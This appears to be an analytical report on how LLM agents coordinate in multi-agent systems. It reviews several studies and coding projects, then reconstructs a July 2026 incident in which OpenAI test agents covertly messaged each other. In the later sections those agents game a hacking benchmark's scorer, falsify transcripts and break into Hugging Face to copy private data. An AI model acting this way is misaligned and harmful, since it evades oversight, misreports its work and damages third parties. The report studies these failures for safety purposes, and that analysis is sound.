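Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular systems that run several agents together, on more than 200 tasks. In one of them, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company, such as the chief executive, a programmer and a tester. Six experts worked through the transcripts and sorted what had gone wrong into 14 kinds of failure. To check that the definitions were clear, annotators labelled some of the same transcripts separately. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The 14 kinds fall into three classes:

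- Specification problems made up 41.8% of the failures. Agents ignored the instructions for the task or for their role, repeated steps, lost the history of the conversation or did not know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents made up 36.9%. An agent withheld something that another needed, ignored what another had told it, or guessed when it should have asked.
- Verification problems made up 21.3%. The team stopped too early, or nobody checked the result properly.

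A later version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* puts the shares at 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%, based on *MAD*, a larger collection of 1,642 transcripts. Three people labelled only 19 of these to measure how well they agreed, and a language model judged the larger collection, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

Only misalignment between agents is a failure of coordination in the sense used here. Even that class includes cases where an agent's reasoning leads to one action and it takes another, which can also happen with an agent working alone. The shares also don't show whether a single agent would have done better. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures only in runs where agents discussed a problem over several rounds and got it wrong. Without the successful runs for comparison, we can't tell which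 of these failures caused the wrong answers.

The failures also depend on how the team is set up. Cemri and colleagues studied teams that shared a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Some of the earlier failures, such as repeating steps and losing the conversation history, don't arise there, but new ones do because an agent can let the team down by faithfully serving the person it works for.

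Agents can also do worse because they adjust to one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents jointly estimated a probability. In one, the agents criticised each other's views, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, they worked in sequence, and the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

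### One agent or several?

To find out whether a team is worth having, one has to compare it with a single agent that has the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the instructions, the tools and the total budget the same and varied only the structure. Besides the single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

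- In an independent team, the agents have no contact. A final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a manager agent divides up the task, hands out the parts and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also send each other some messages directly.

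The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and the relative change in that rate with two of the team structures. For example, centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 81%.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
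| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all results, using a team made almost no difference on average (−0.3%), but some gains and losses were very large.

The transcripts suggest that teams do better when the work can be divided. When a team assesses a company, one agent can read news about regulation, another can read the official filings, and a third can look at operations. The manager then combines their findings. A single agent has to do all this in sequence and runs out of budget before it gets very far. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, only requires looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place, and crafting. The centralised team assigned one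 agent to research the recipe, although looking it up is instant, and another to check the inventory, although every agent could see it. Only the third agent had a necessary job. Because the total budget was fixed, messages between the agents used up tokens that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but their own checks give it weaker support. The term for this effect in their statistical model was no longer clearly significant once they accounted for results on the same benchmark not being independent. The term that stayed significant means only that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The rule did correctly predict the outcome for 94% of the combinations of model and task on the two benchmarks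 they added later. I would treat it as a reasonable first guess. Whether the task splits into parts seems to matter more, since financial analysis and Minecraft crafting had almost the same complexity score but opposite results.

### How errors spread

An independent team has nobody to catch a mistake, so each agent's errors go straight into the combined answer. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors and failures of coordination grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised ones, 5.1 times in hybrid ones and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures measure extra work in the transcripts, not wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53.4% for single agents. Once the researchers had accounted for their other measures of coordination, the error factor did not significantly predict how well a team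 did.

The benefit of a check is clearer for particular kinds of error. In 24.1% of cases, agents in independent teams left out a fact that they had already established and now needed. The rate was 8.3% in centralised teams, where the manager could put the fact back. Contradictions also became rarer when a manager or a debate exposed them. But hybrid teams, which had both a manager and direct messages, misread messages or clashed over tasks far more often than centralised teams (12.4% compared with 1.8%), because the extra channels gave agents more ways to misunderstand each other.

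Larger teams also put more of their effort into talking. In these experiments, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed token budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too few tokens left for reasoning. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, so this limit may not apply to projects that use millions. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents that build applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. However, a team can use few tokens per agent without producing good software.

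### Telling coordination from similarity

Kim and colleagues also measured how similar the agents' outputs were within a team. Independent agents, which never exchanged a message, scored 0.48, and decentralised agents, which debated at length, scored 0.50. Similarity is therefore nearly useless as a sign of coordination between copies of one model. Mixing different models did not help much. On web research, centralised teams of mixed models did worse than teams of the stronger model alone, by an average of 12.6 percentage points.

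A better test would use a task where acting alike is a handicap. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a guessing game that psychologists had designed for people. Each agent in a group names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many are in the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

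Suppose ten identical agents must each guess a whole number so that their guesses add up to 205. If they all guess 20, the total is 200, and they hear that it is too low. If they all then guess 21, the total is 210, which is too high. They can go back and forth forever, because ten equal whole numbers never add up to 205. The group can only succeed if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs. Groups of people manage this reliably by taking on different roles, with some reacting strongly to the feedback and others hardly at all.

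Riedl's measure is based on mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing helps to predict another. He focuses on synergy, the information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. For example, a light might be on only when exactly one of its two switches is up. Looking at one switch doesn't help us predict whether the light is on, but we can tell by looking at both. If the switches always moved together, the second would be redundant, because it would add nothing to what we had learned from the first.

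One of his tests applies this to the group's error, the difference between the total and the target:

Score = *I*(error now; error next round) − Σ *I*(one agent's guess now; error next round)

*I* is mutual information, and the sum is over all the agents. A positive score means that the state of the whole group predicts its next result better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. The score can miss real synergy because the sum counts repeated guesses several times, which lowers the score. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents, and how well three agents together predict the group's next error.

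A high score could still be a coincidence, so he compared it with scores from shuffled records. In one kind of shuffle, he shifted each agent's guesses in time, so that each agent still behaved like itself but its guesses no longer lined up with the others'. In another, he mixed up which agent had made which guess, to test whether it mattered that particular agents kept particular roles.

The main experiment had 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 for each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

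Riedl found signs of synergy with all three prompts, but the evidence is statistical and somewhat fragile. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the first test at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The result was significant when all the groups were combined, and it held up against baselines without coordination. With the rules alone, the agents' guesses hardly predicted where the group was heading. Personas made the agents differ from each other in lasting ways, but the group still did not stabilise. The agents' guesses became both different and aligned with the target only when the agents also thought about the others.

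Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups that had both did better. This may be because a group needs enough overlap to work toward the same goal and enough difference to keep its members from all making the same moves. Agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless chains of thought while trying to reconcile their own strategy with the group's confusing feedback. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mostly failed to stop going back and forth.

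The agents in this game could not see each other, and they all received the same feedback. Shared feedback can link the behaviour of agents that take no account of one another, and time-shifting the guesses removes that link along with any real coordination. Riedl's other baselines partly address this problem. He also found that three agents together predicted little more than the best pair among them, and suggests that each agent was adjusting to the group's total instead of to particular agents. This is a weak form of coordination, and it was useful only with a prompt. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests like this for any claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts. Few such claims have been tested this way, partly because the test is much easier to apply to a series of numbers than to a software project.

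### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A real project in February 2026 produced a situation much like that of the ten identical guessers. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. He wanted it to compile Linux. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

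The team had no manager, and the agents could not message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the project and then merged its changes into a shared one. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file called a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the project forced the second to choose another. Otherwise, Carlini let each agent decide what to do, and it usually took what he calls the "next most obvious" problem.

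This resembles loosely directed search, and it worked well at first. The compiler had hundreds of separate tests to pass, so an agent could always pick up another failing test. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is effectively one enormous test. Each agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents did no better than one. They had a common goal and a shared project in which they could have left each other notes, but they apparently did not divide up the work on the kernel.

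Carlini divided the work for them by writing a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler known to work, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled. Different agents now ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

He also found or wrote the tests and designed their output so that the agents could use it. Because every session started with an empty memory, he told the agents to keep progress notes for their successors. He gave some of them special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added a system that checked every change. He says most of his effort went into this environment.

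The compiler can build a working Linux and passes 99% of most standard test suites, but the code it generates is slow, and it relies on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compares the compiler to the work of a strong undergraduate team. It is hard to judge how much of this success came from teamwork, because Carlini doesn't report giving the same budget to a single agent. Earlier Claude models did much worse on the same project, so a good deal of the success is due to the model.

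### Planners and workers

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens.

In Cursor's first arrangement, all the agents were equals and had to coordinate among themselves. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, this failed because the agents' locks became a bottleneck and the agents became averse to risk. They may have avoided risk because no agent was responsible for the whole project, so each could make small, safe changes and leave the difficult parts to others. Carlini's agents also used locks, which may have worked better for him because he had fewer agents and, for most of the project, a long list of small, separate problems.

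The arrangement that worked for Cursor was a hierarchy. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes planners and sub-planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Cursor also built software to manage the agents, which Fortune (2026) credits with preventing chaos among hundreds of them. ZenML lists a web browser with over a million lines of code, written in about a week, and a three-week conversion of existing code that added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000.

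Cursor's later system ran thousands of agents to build a browser. According to the company's account, summarised in Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a single agent given the whole project was overwhelmed. Giving agents separate roles for planning, carrying out and evaluating the work helped, but they still had trouble staying synchronised and sharing resources. In the final design, a top-level planner divides the project among sub-planners, which assign tasks to workers. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, also describes the browser as built by thousands of parallel agents.

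In this design, agents divided up the job themselves, whereas Carlini had to do the dividing for his. This shows that models can split a very large job into parts, at least when that is their assigned role. The equal agents in Cursor's first attempt could presumably have done the same, but they did not organise themselves this way, and the company's engineers introduced the hierarchy after seeing that attempt fail. Similarly, Riedl's agents could take account of others, but this ability made little difference until they were prompted to use it.

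A hierarchy also reduces the need for coordination. A worker with a self-contained task doesn't have to know what hundreds of others are doing, so most coordination happens between a planner and the few agents directly below it. This probably explains how Cursor could use so many agents when Kim and colleagues found that communication already used too much of small teams' budgets. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Cursor's budgets were far larger and its headline figures are mostly lines of code, which don't show whether a smaller team could have written something better.

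### Groups without a common task

If agents organised themselves readily, we might expect to see them do so without being given a joint task. The two best-known places to look are the AI Village and Moltbook, but people influenced both too much for us to tell from either whether agents readily organise themselves.

In the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, several agents each have a computer and share a group chat that the public can follow. The organisers usually set a goal, such as raising money for charity, but in some periods they leave the choice to the agents. Even then, the organisers have chosen the models, supplied the tools and written the standing instructions. In the early months, visitors could also write in the chat and suggest things to do. If the agents settle on a joint project, it is therefore hard to know how much of the idea was theirs.

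Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Owners set up the agents and could give them a personality or tell them what to post, and people could also post while pretending to be agents. Within days the site had posts about founding a religion and about ways to talk without people listening, which some observers took as signs that agents were organising. A striking post may reflect what an agent tends to do when left alone, what its owner asked for, or what somebody thought would attract attention.

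Even posts that nobody dictated would be weak evidence of coordination, because many of the agents run on the same few models. A thousand agents might praise a new religion for the same reason that the ten all guess 20. It would be stronger evidence if some of them had divided up a job, relied on each other's parts and finished something that none was doing alone. The July 2026 incident is a better place to look for this, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and nobody had told them to work together.

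## How well did the agents in the July 2026 incident coordinate?

OpenAI intended every agent in its July 2026 test to work alone. Within five days, about 1,200 of them had found a way to write to one another, passed on notes, assigned tasks and made rules about shared property. In the same five days, about 700 attacked another company together. The agents also overwrote each other's files, acted on bad forecasts and never achieved the goal most of them were working towards.

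*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### A test for isolated agents

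The test, called ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each task names a program and a known flaw in it, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions did not allow any other method. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards, with budgets of different sizes, and many ran for days. Each agent had its own closed-off computer without direct internet access, but all could install software from one shared store, where they could notice what others were fetching.

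Some of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents with larger budgets, which gave them more time to look for a way around an impossible task, were also more likely to join the discussion.

About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, and about 95% on an internal model that has several names. Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, which stands for "highly-persistent internal model" and which they describe as OpenAI's own term. OpenAI's report calls it an "internal-only research model", and Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, calls it IM1. All three descriptions fit the same model, which drove most of the activity and which OpenAI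 never intended to release. (A different internal model was behind some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.)

OpenAI had trained the internal model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. During its training, agents were already leaving each other messages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note in the shared store asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day, and a message board grew out of them. In early July, the agents' heavy use brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages, but the incident responders had not understood what the board was. Nobody told the July agents to look for each other, but their model had learned in training that doing so could help.

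### From one message to 1,200 agents

An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the new board. It had discovered that it could create folders in the shared store. Some hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that it could put messages in folder names, and it asked whoever might be reading for ideas.

Wijk and colleagues date this message to about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, while OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt store to 16:01. They may only be defining the first message differently, since the founder had begun creating test folders about seven hours before it wrote to anyone. Agents had also been using a separate, smaller board that the founder did not know about since the afternoon.

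Three hours after the founder's message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The board kept growing as OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

In the first hours, most messages came from agents helping each other find valid solutions to their tasks. By 10 July, most concerned ways of fooling the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. That morning, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted its version, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues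 count as active on the board then, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. A third agent gained much deeper access that afternoon, by which time most of the board's messages concerned the attack.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. One assumed the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait, while others recognised that their login details no longer worked.

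When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July about other agent activity led OpenAI to connect it to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI then stopped the test and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

### Requests, replies and a handover

A typical message gave the sender's name, the time, a few abbreviated words about the subject and a label to use in the reply. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to contain far too little context. They suggest that the agents already shared the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Carlini's agents kept fixing the same bug partly because they were so alike, but here being alike also let the agents communicate with less text.

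Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages and files sent between 7 and 13 July as follows:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about 5% of these messages were openly about coordination, and most of the rest are what one would expect from separate searchers sharing a notice board. The 5% figure is too low, though, because the software sorted messages by their opening words. It counted an order that began like a reply as information, and at least one of the assignments that Wijk and colleagues quote began that way. At least 24,778 messages were replies that named a particular sender or recipient, so many agents were talking to each other and not just posting to the whole group.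 Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams. A few agents bargained, for example by offering to watch over another agent's file in return for the same service.

The most useful exchange may have been a handover. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It took a similar name and asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted its notes as a file in several pieces. The new agent saw from them that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, so it skipped that step. The two agents arranged this handover themselves, whereas Carlini had to tell his agents to leave notes for their successors.

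The notes also contained a mistake. By then, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. The founder warned its successor that this was no use because the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The successor accepted the warning and organised much of its later work around it. Menon and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models the transcript of an agent that had already drifted, although those models inherited a wrong goal rather than a false belief.

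### One coordinator among many

The successor soon decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and it complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". It then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July but had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier.

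The successor's influence went further than its own messages, because agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from a sixth to a half. Some of the agents that received this work may not have done it.

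One example of coordination is the agents' project to learn about the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does. An agent called 49903 realised that an agent could leave behind a small program that would use the board to report to the others once scoring began. This was risky because a faulty program could interrupt the scoring and make the agent that left it fail.

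Several agents with little budget left tried it on 9 July. A few reports came back, but most showed only that something had read the flag, and the agents lost interest. The successor then revived the project by appointing a series of owners and telling them to recruit agents that were about to finish. The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early on 11 July, one recruit received files and corrections from perhaps a dozen other agents, and its program sent back the first part of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to target their own programs more precisely. The agent that had proposed the idea became nervous about a more ambitious version and deleted it minutes before it would have submitted it.

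One agent had the idea, another organised the work, others found volunteers and improved the program, and the agent that ran it could not benefit from the result. This is closer to real division of labour than anything in Riedl's guessing game, where each agent seemed to adjust only to the group's total.

Nobody commanded the whole group, however. The successor sent some assignments once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, but other agents were the main coordinators and directed their peers into separate "lanes". In Cursor's first large project, equal agents never formed a hierarchy, and the company's engineers had to introduce one. In the July incident, several agents became coordinators without such help. That could be because the internal model was trained to collaborate, because it was more capable, or because agents with very large budgets had time to organise others. No experiment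 has separated these explanations.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

Many agents were trying to change the same files and accounts, so they developed rules about who could do so. The owner of a shared item was the agent responsible for it. Agents used "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, "stop" and "go" had their usual meanings, and a veto was an objection that blocked a proposed action.

These rules sometimes worked well. One team had built an easier version of a test program and stored it where they hoped the test would pick it up. Only one member, the owner, was allowed to write to that location. Then the file disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A second member had a copy but hesitated to break the single-writer rule. While it waited, it tested its copy, looked up how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, and announced a countdown so that others could object.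 Nobody objected, so it restored the file. The owner eventually returned, thanked the second member for taking over, and promised not to write to the location in the meantime.

In another case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first one dropped it.

The agents also started to sign messages with cryptographic signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Soon afterwards, a coordinator began signing its messages and others followed. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not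 that the sender had any right to the name it first claimed. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. By this time most of the agents had been gone for more than a day, so the agents did not use signatures during the busiest period.

### How the mailbox spread

An idea that appears throughout a group may have spread from one member, or many members may have had it independently. When the members are near copies of each other, telling which happened requires a detailed record. Wijk and colleagues were able to tell for the personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for one agent.

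The board had become unwieldy by the evening of 9 July, when the list of its top-level messages alone took up 14 megabytes. At 21:13, an agent created a mailbox and announced it on the board, but nobody ever put anything in it.

About five hours later, a different agent ran into the same problem. It decided to create a folder for replies, noting that this was not the existing custom. Wijk and colleagues believe that it had not seen the first mailbox. A few minutes later, it tried to leave a message in the mailbox of another agent with the same task, but that agent had none, so it posted to the main board as usual. About five hours after that, the other agent left a message in the new mailbox, and by 11 July it had created its own.

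A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after the second. Seven minutes later, another agent looked inside it, reasoned that a similar mailbox would shorten its own list of messages, and copied the arrangement. This is the earliest clear case of copying the investigators found. The agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

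The two inventions are weak evidence of coordination, since neither agent needed the other to come up with its idea. The later copying is much better evidence, because one agent changed its behaviour after seeing what another had done. The first mailbox shows how easily a sensible idea could fail to catch on. It seems to have been no worse than the second, but the second agent had a partner with the same task that eventually used its mailbox.

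### Where coordination broke down

The board's size made it hard for agents to know what others were doing. The founder set up its board without noticing the earlier one. It later believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, when its own messages had drawn them in. The successor complained on its first day about duplicated work, and when it assigned work it often told agents what to avoid because someone else was already doing it. This may have reduced the duplication, but nobody has measured how much remained.

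The rules worked only if agents read the board in time and chose to obey. One agent proposed a fairly risky action, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. Nobody answered, and it took the silence as permission. Another agent had issued a hold but found that someone had overwritten its shared files anyway, so a job it had scheduled would now run the wrong thing. It suspected a reckless or malicious colleague and rushed to change the files back. A third said that many agents were violating a hold that it intended to keep respecting.

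Anyone could post under any name, and agents often had similar names because they took them from their tasks. This led to the accidental impersonation on 13 July and to suspicions that some messages were deliberate fakes. Agents' computers also occasionally crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased the agents' recent memory but left their posts on the board. One agent noticed messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

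False alarms were common in the scorer project. Agents tested their reporting programs by reading the flag themselves, which sent the board a false signal that the scorer had arrived. Several apologised. Wijk and colleagues counted 351 messages that looked like reports from these programs and expect that most were not genuine reports of scoring.

The agents made some of their worst forecasts about the crashes, which came in waves. They wanted to predict the crashes to protect their work and because they hoped that a restart might load one of their easier test programs. On 9 July, one agent announced on very little evidence that the crashes were periodic, gave a time for the next wave and told a team to prepare. The wave did not come, and others quickly pointed this out. The agents did not expect the two large waves that arrived around midnight on the night of 10–11 July. Another agent then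 wrongly assumed that the interval between these two waves would repeat, warned others of the next wave and persuaded some to hurry their plans.

Files often failed to arrive intact. Agents had to split them into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit the board. The investigators identified 5,855 files over the board's whole life and could decode 4,489 of them. Some of the rest may have been complete but impossible for the investigators' software to reassemble, while others were clearly missing pieces.

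The most serious error, shared across the agents' board, was the belief that the scorer would read their transcripts. The agents had concluded this from the published paper about ExploitGym, and therefore refused to submit the flags they could calculate. They also believed that seeing the calculated flag would spoil an agent's later attempts, and warned newcomers not to look at it. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the supposed check. If Wijk and colleagues are right that the scorer did not read transcripts, any of these agents could have submitted its calculated flag on the first night and received a perfect score.

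More communication would not necessarily have corrected this belief. No agent learned its own score in time to tell the others, so the belief was hard to test. The reporting programs were partly an attempt to test it. But each newcomer to the board found the belief treated as common knowledge, which gave it authority. Having a thousand agents did little to help, because near copies that read the same paper tend to draw the same conclusion.

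### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some projects did what they set out to do. For example, the agents built shared tools for reaching the internet and gained administrator access to the shared store. But as far as the investigators could see, by 13 July the group had not found what most of the work was for, a general way to get past the scorer. Four of the projects fell short in these ways:

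| Project | What the group managed | What it did not manage |
|---|---|---|
| Replace test programs with easier ones | Built easier versions and apparently placed them in the shared store | Getting the test to use one |
| Learn how the scorer worked | Recovered the beginning of the command that started it | Finding a general way to fool it |
| Explain the crashes | Built an automatic log that recorded when they happened | Causing one on purpose or forecasting them reliably |
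| Search Hugging Face for clues | Gained extensive access and copied private data | Finding anything that helped to fool the scorer |

Some agents also altered parts of their own records, which Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of the transcripts.

OpenAI judges the agents more favourably, reporting that the group "successfully completed its objectives". That is a fair description of the break-in if the objective was access to Hugging Face's systems. But the agents wanted that access mainly to get past the scorer, and they failed to do so. This failure is slightly weaker evidence of poor coordination because many runs ended early, leaving the most active coordinators no chance to finish.

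Some milestones depended on coordination more than others. The scorer project did so most clearly, because a lone agent cannot receive a report sent after its own run has ended. Wijk and colleagues add that some other experiments were only possible because agents risked their own tasks to run them. One such agent tried to force its computer to restart and sent no further messages. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test. An agent working alone would have learned nothing from the attempt, because its run would have been over.

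For the other projects, the judgement is based on the investigators' sense of what one agent could do. They say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and they worry that the AI agents they used to read the transcripts exaggerated how well the group coordinated. There is also no control group of the same agents with the same budgets but no way to communicate, like the independent teams Kim and colleagues ran, so the benefit of the board can't be measured. Some of the success must have come from numbers alone, because with so many capable agents searching for days, a few would probably have found something important even in isolation.

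The attack on Hugging Face seems to have depended on both one agent's own work and the board the agents shared. That agent got a long way by itself, finding the login details and, 19 hours later, the first way into the servers, although it had probably taken up the search at another agent's request. The board made the attack faster and larger. Participation was climbing steeply within about an hour and a half of the discovery, and a different agent gained deeper access that afternoon. In an isolated test, the first agent's discovery would have stayed in its own transcript unless that agent had managed to exploit it alone.

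## What were the agents in the July 2026 incident trying to achieve?

OpenAI had told each agent to exploit one known flaw in one program. Within four days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with those programs. Most of the steps in between make sense as attempts to get a passing score, given what the agents believed. But many agents joined the attack with little idea what they would find, and others gave up their own chances to help the rest, so it is hard to say whether they shared a consistent goal or acted on opportunities as they arose.

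### From an impossible task to Hugging Face

The agent that founded the message board had to exploit a real bug in its target program, but the program discarded whatever the bug affected, so the bug could never lead to the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs have no solution of the intended kind. Agents were told in their instructions that they would fail if they used any other method.

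Getting the flag without the bug was much easier. ExploitGym calculates each flag from details of the task and a value called a seed, and its public code shows how. Within an hour of the founder's first message, another agent suggested that OpenAI had kept the default seed. A third agent, which had extracted the real flag from its own program, later confirmed that the calculation produced the same flag. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours.

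The agents on the board were wary of using calculated flags. The published version of ExploitGym checks both that the flag is right and that the agent got it through the intended flaw, so the agents expected the scorer to check where the flag first appeared in their transcripts. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag.

An agent with these beliefs had to appear to have captured the flag properly. If it was poisoned, it also had to remove the evidence that it had seen the flag before. In the large projects on the board, agents pursued these two aims by trying to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify transcripts or interfere with the scorer. Knowing how the scorer worked would have helped, but agents could not watch it.

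On the morning of 9 July, the founder noticed that Hugging Face held recordings of another model, GLM-5, working on CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The owner had restricted access to the recordings, so the founder asked the board whether anyone had login details. Agents that later broke into Hugging Face hoped to find the scorer's code, or transcripts that would show what the scorer accepted. Some thought that the scorer or the target programs might run on Hugging Face's servers, though Wijk and colleagues could not establish why they thought this.

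OpenAI's agents had turned to Hugging Face before. OpenAI found that on 13 May, an agent in training was missing a file for its task and searched the site, guessing that the task came from there. It used a login token that somebody had left exposed on the internet.

### A correct answer that agents held back

The agents' belief about the scorer was reasonable but wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the investigators' view that the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so a calculated flag would have passed. Many agents had known the right flag for days when they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores. The company describes the episode as a failed "metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned incorrectly about how the test awarded marks.

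Given what the agents mistakenly believed about the scorer, their actions look like attempts to pass the test. Someone who didn't know about that belief would see only that they had the right answer, kept it to themselves and broke into another company, and would naturally conclude that they no longer cared about the test and wanted access for its own sake. The agent that switched off the invoice test was ambiguous for the same reason, because its action fitted several combinations of belief and desire. Here the agents' belief appears in their messages and chains of thought, though how far such reasoning reveals motives is a separate question.

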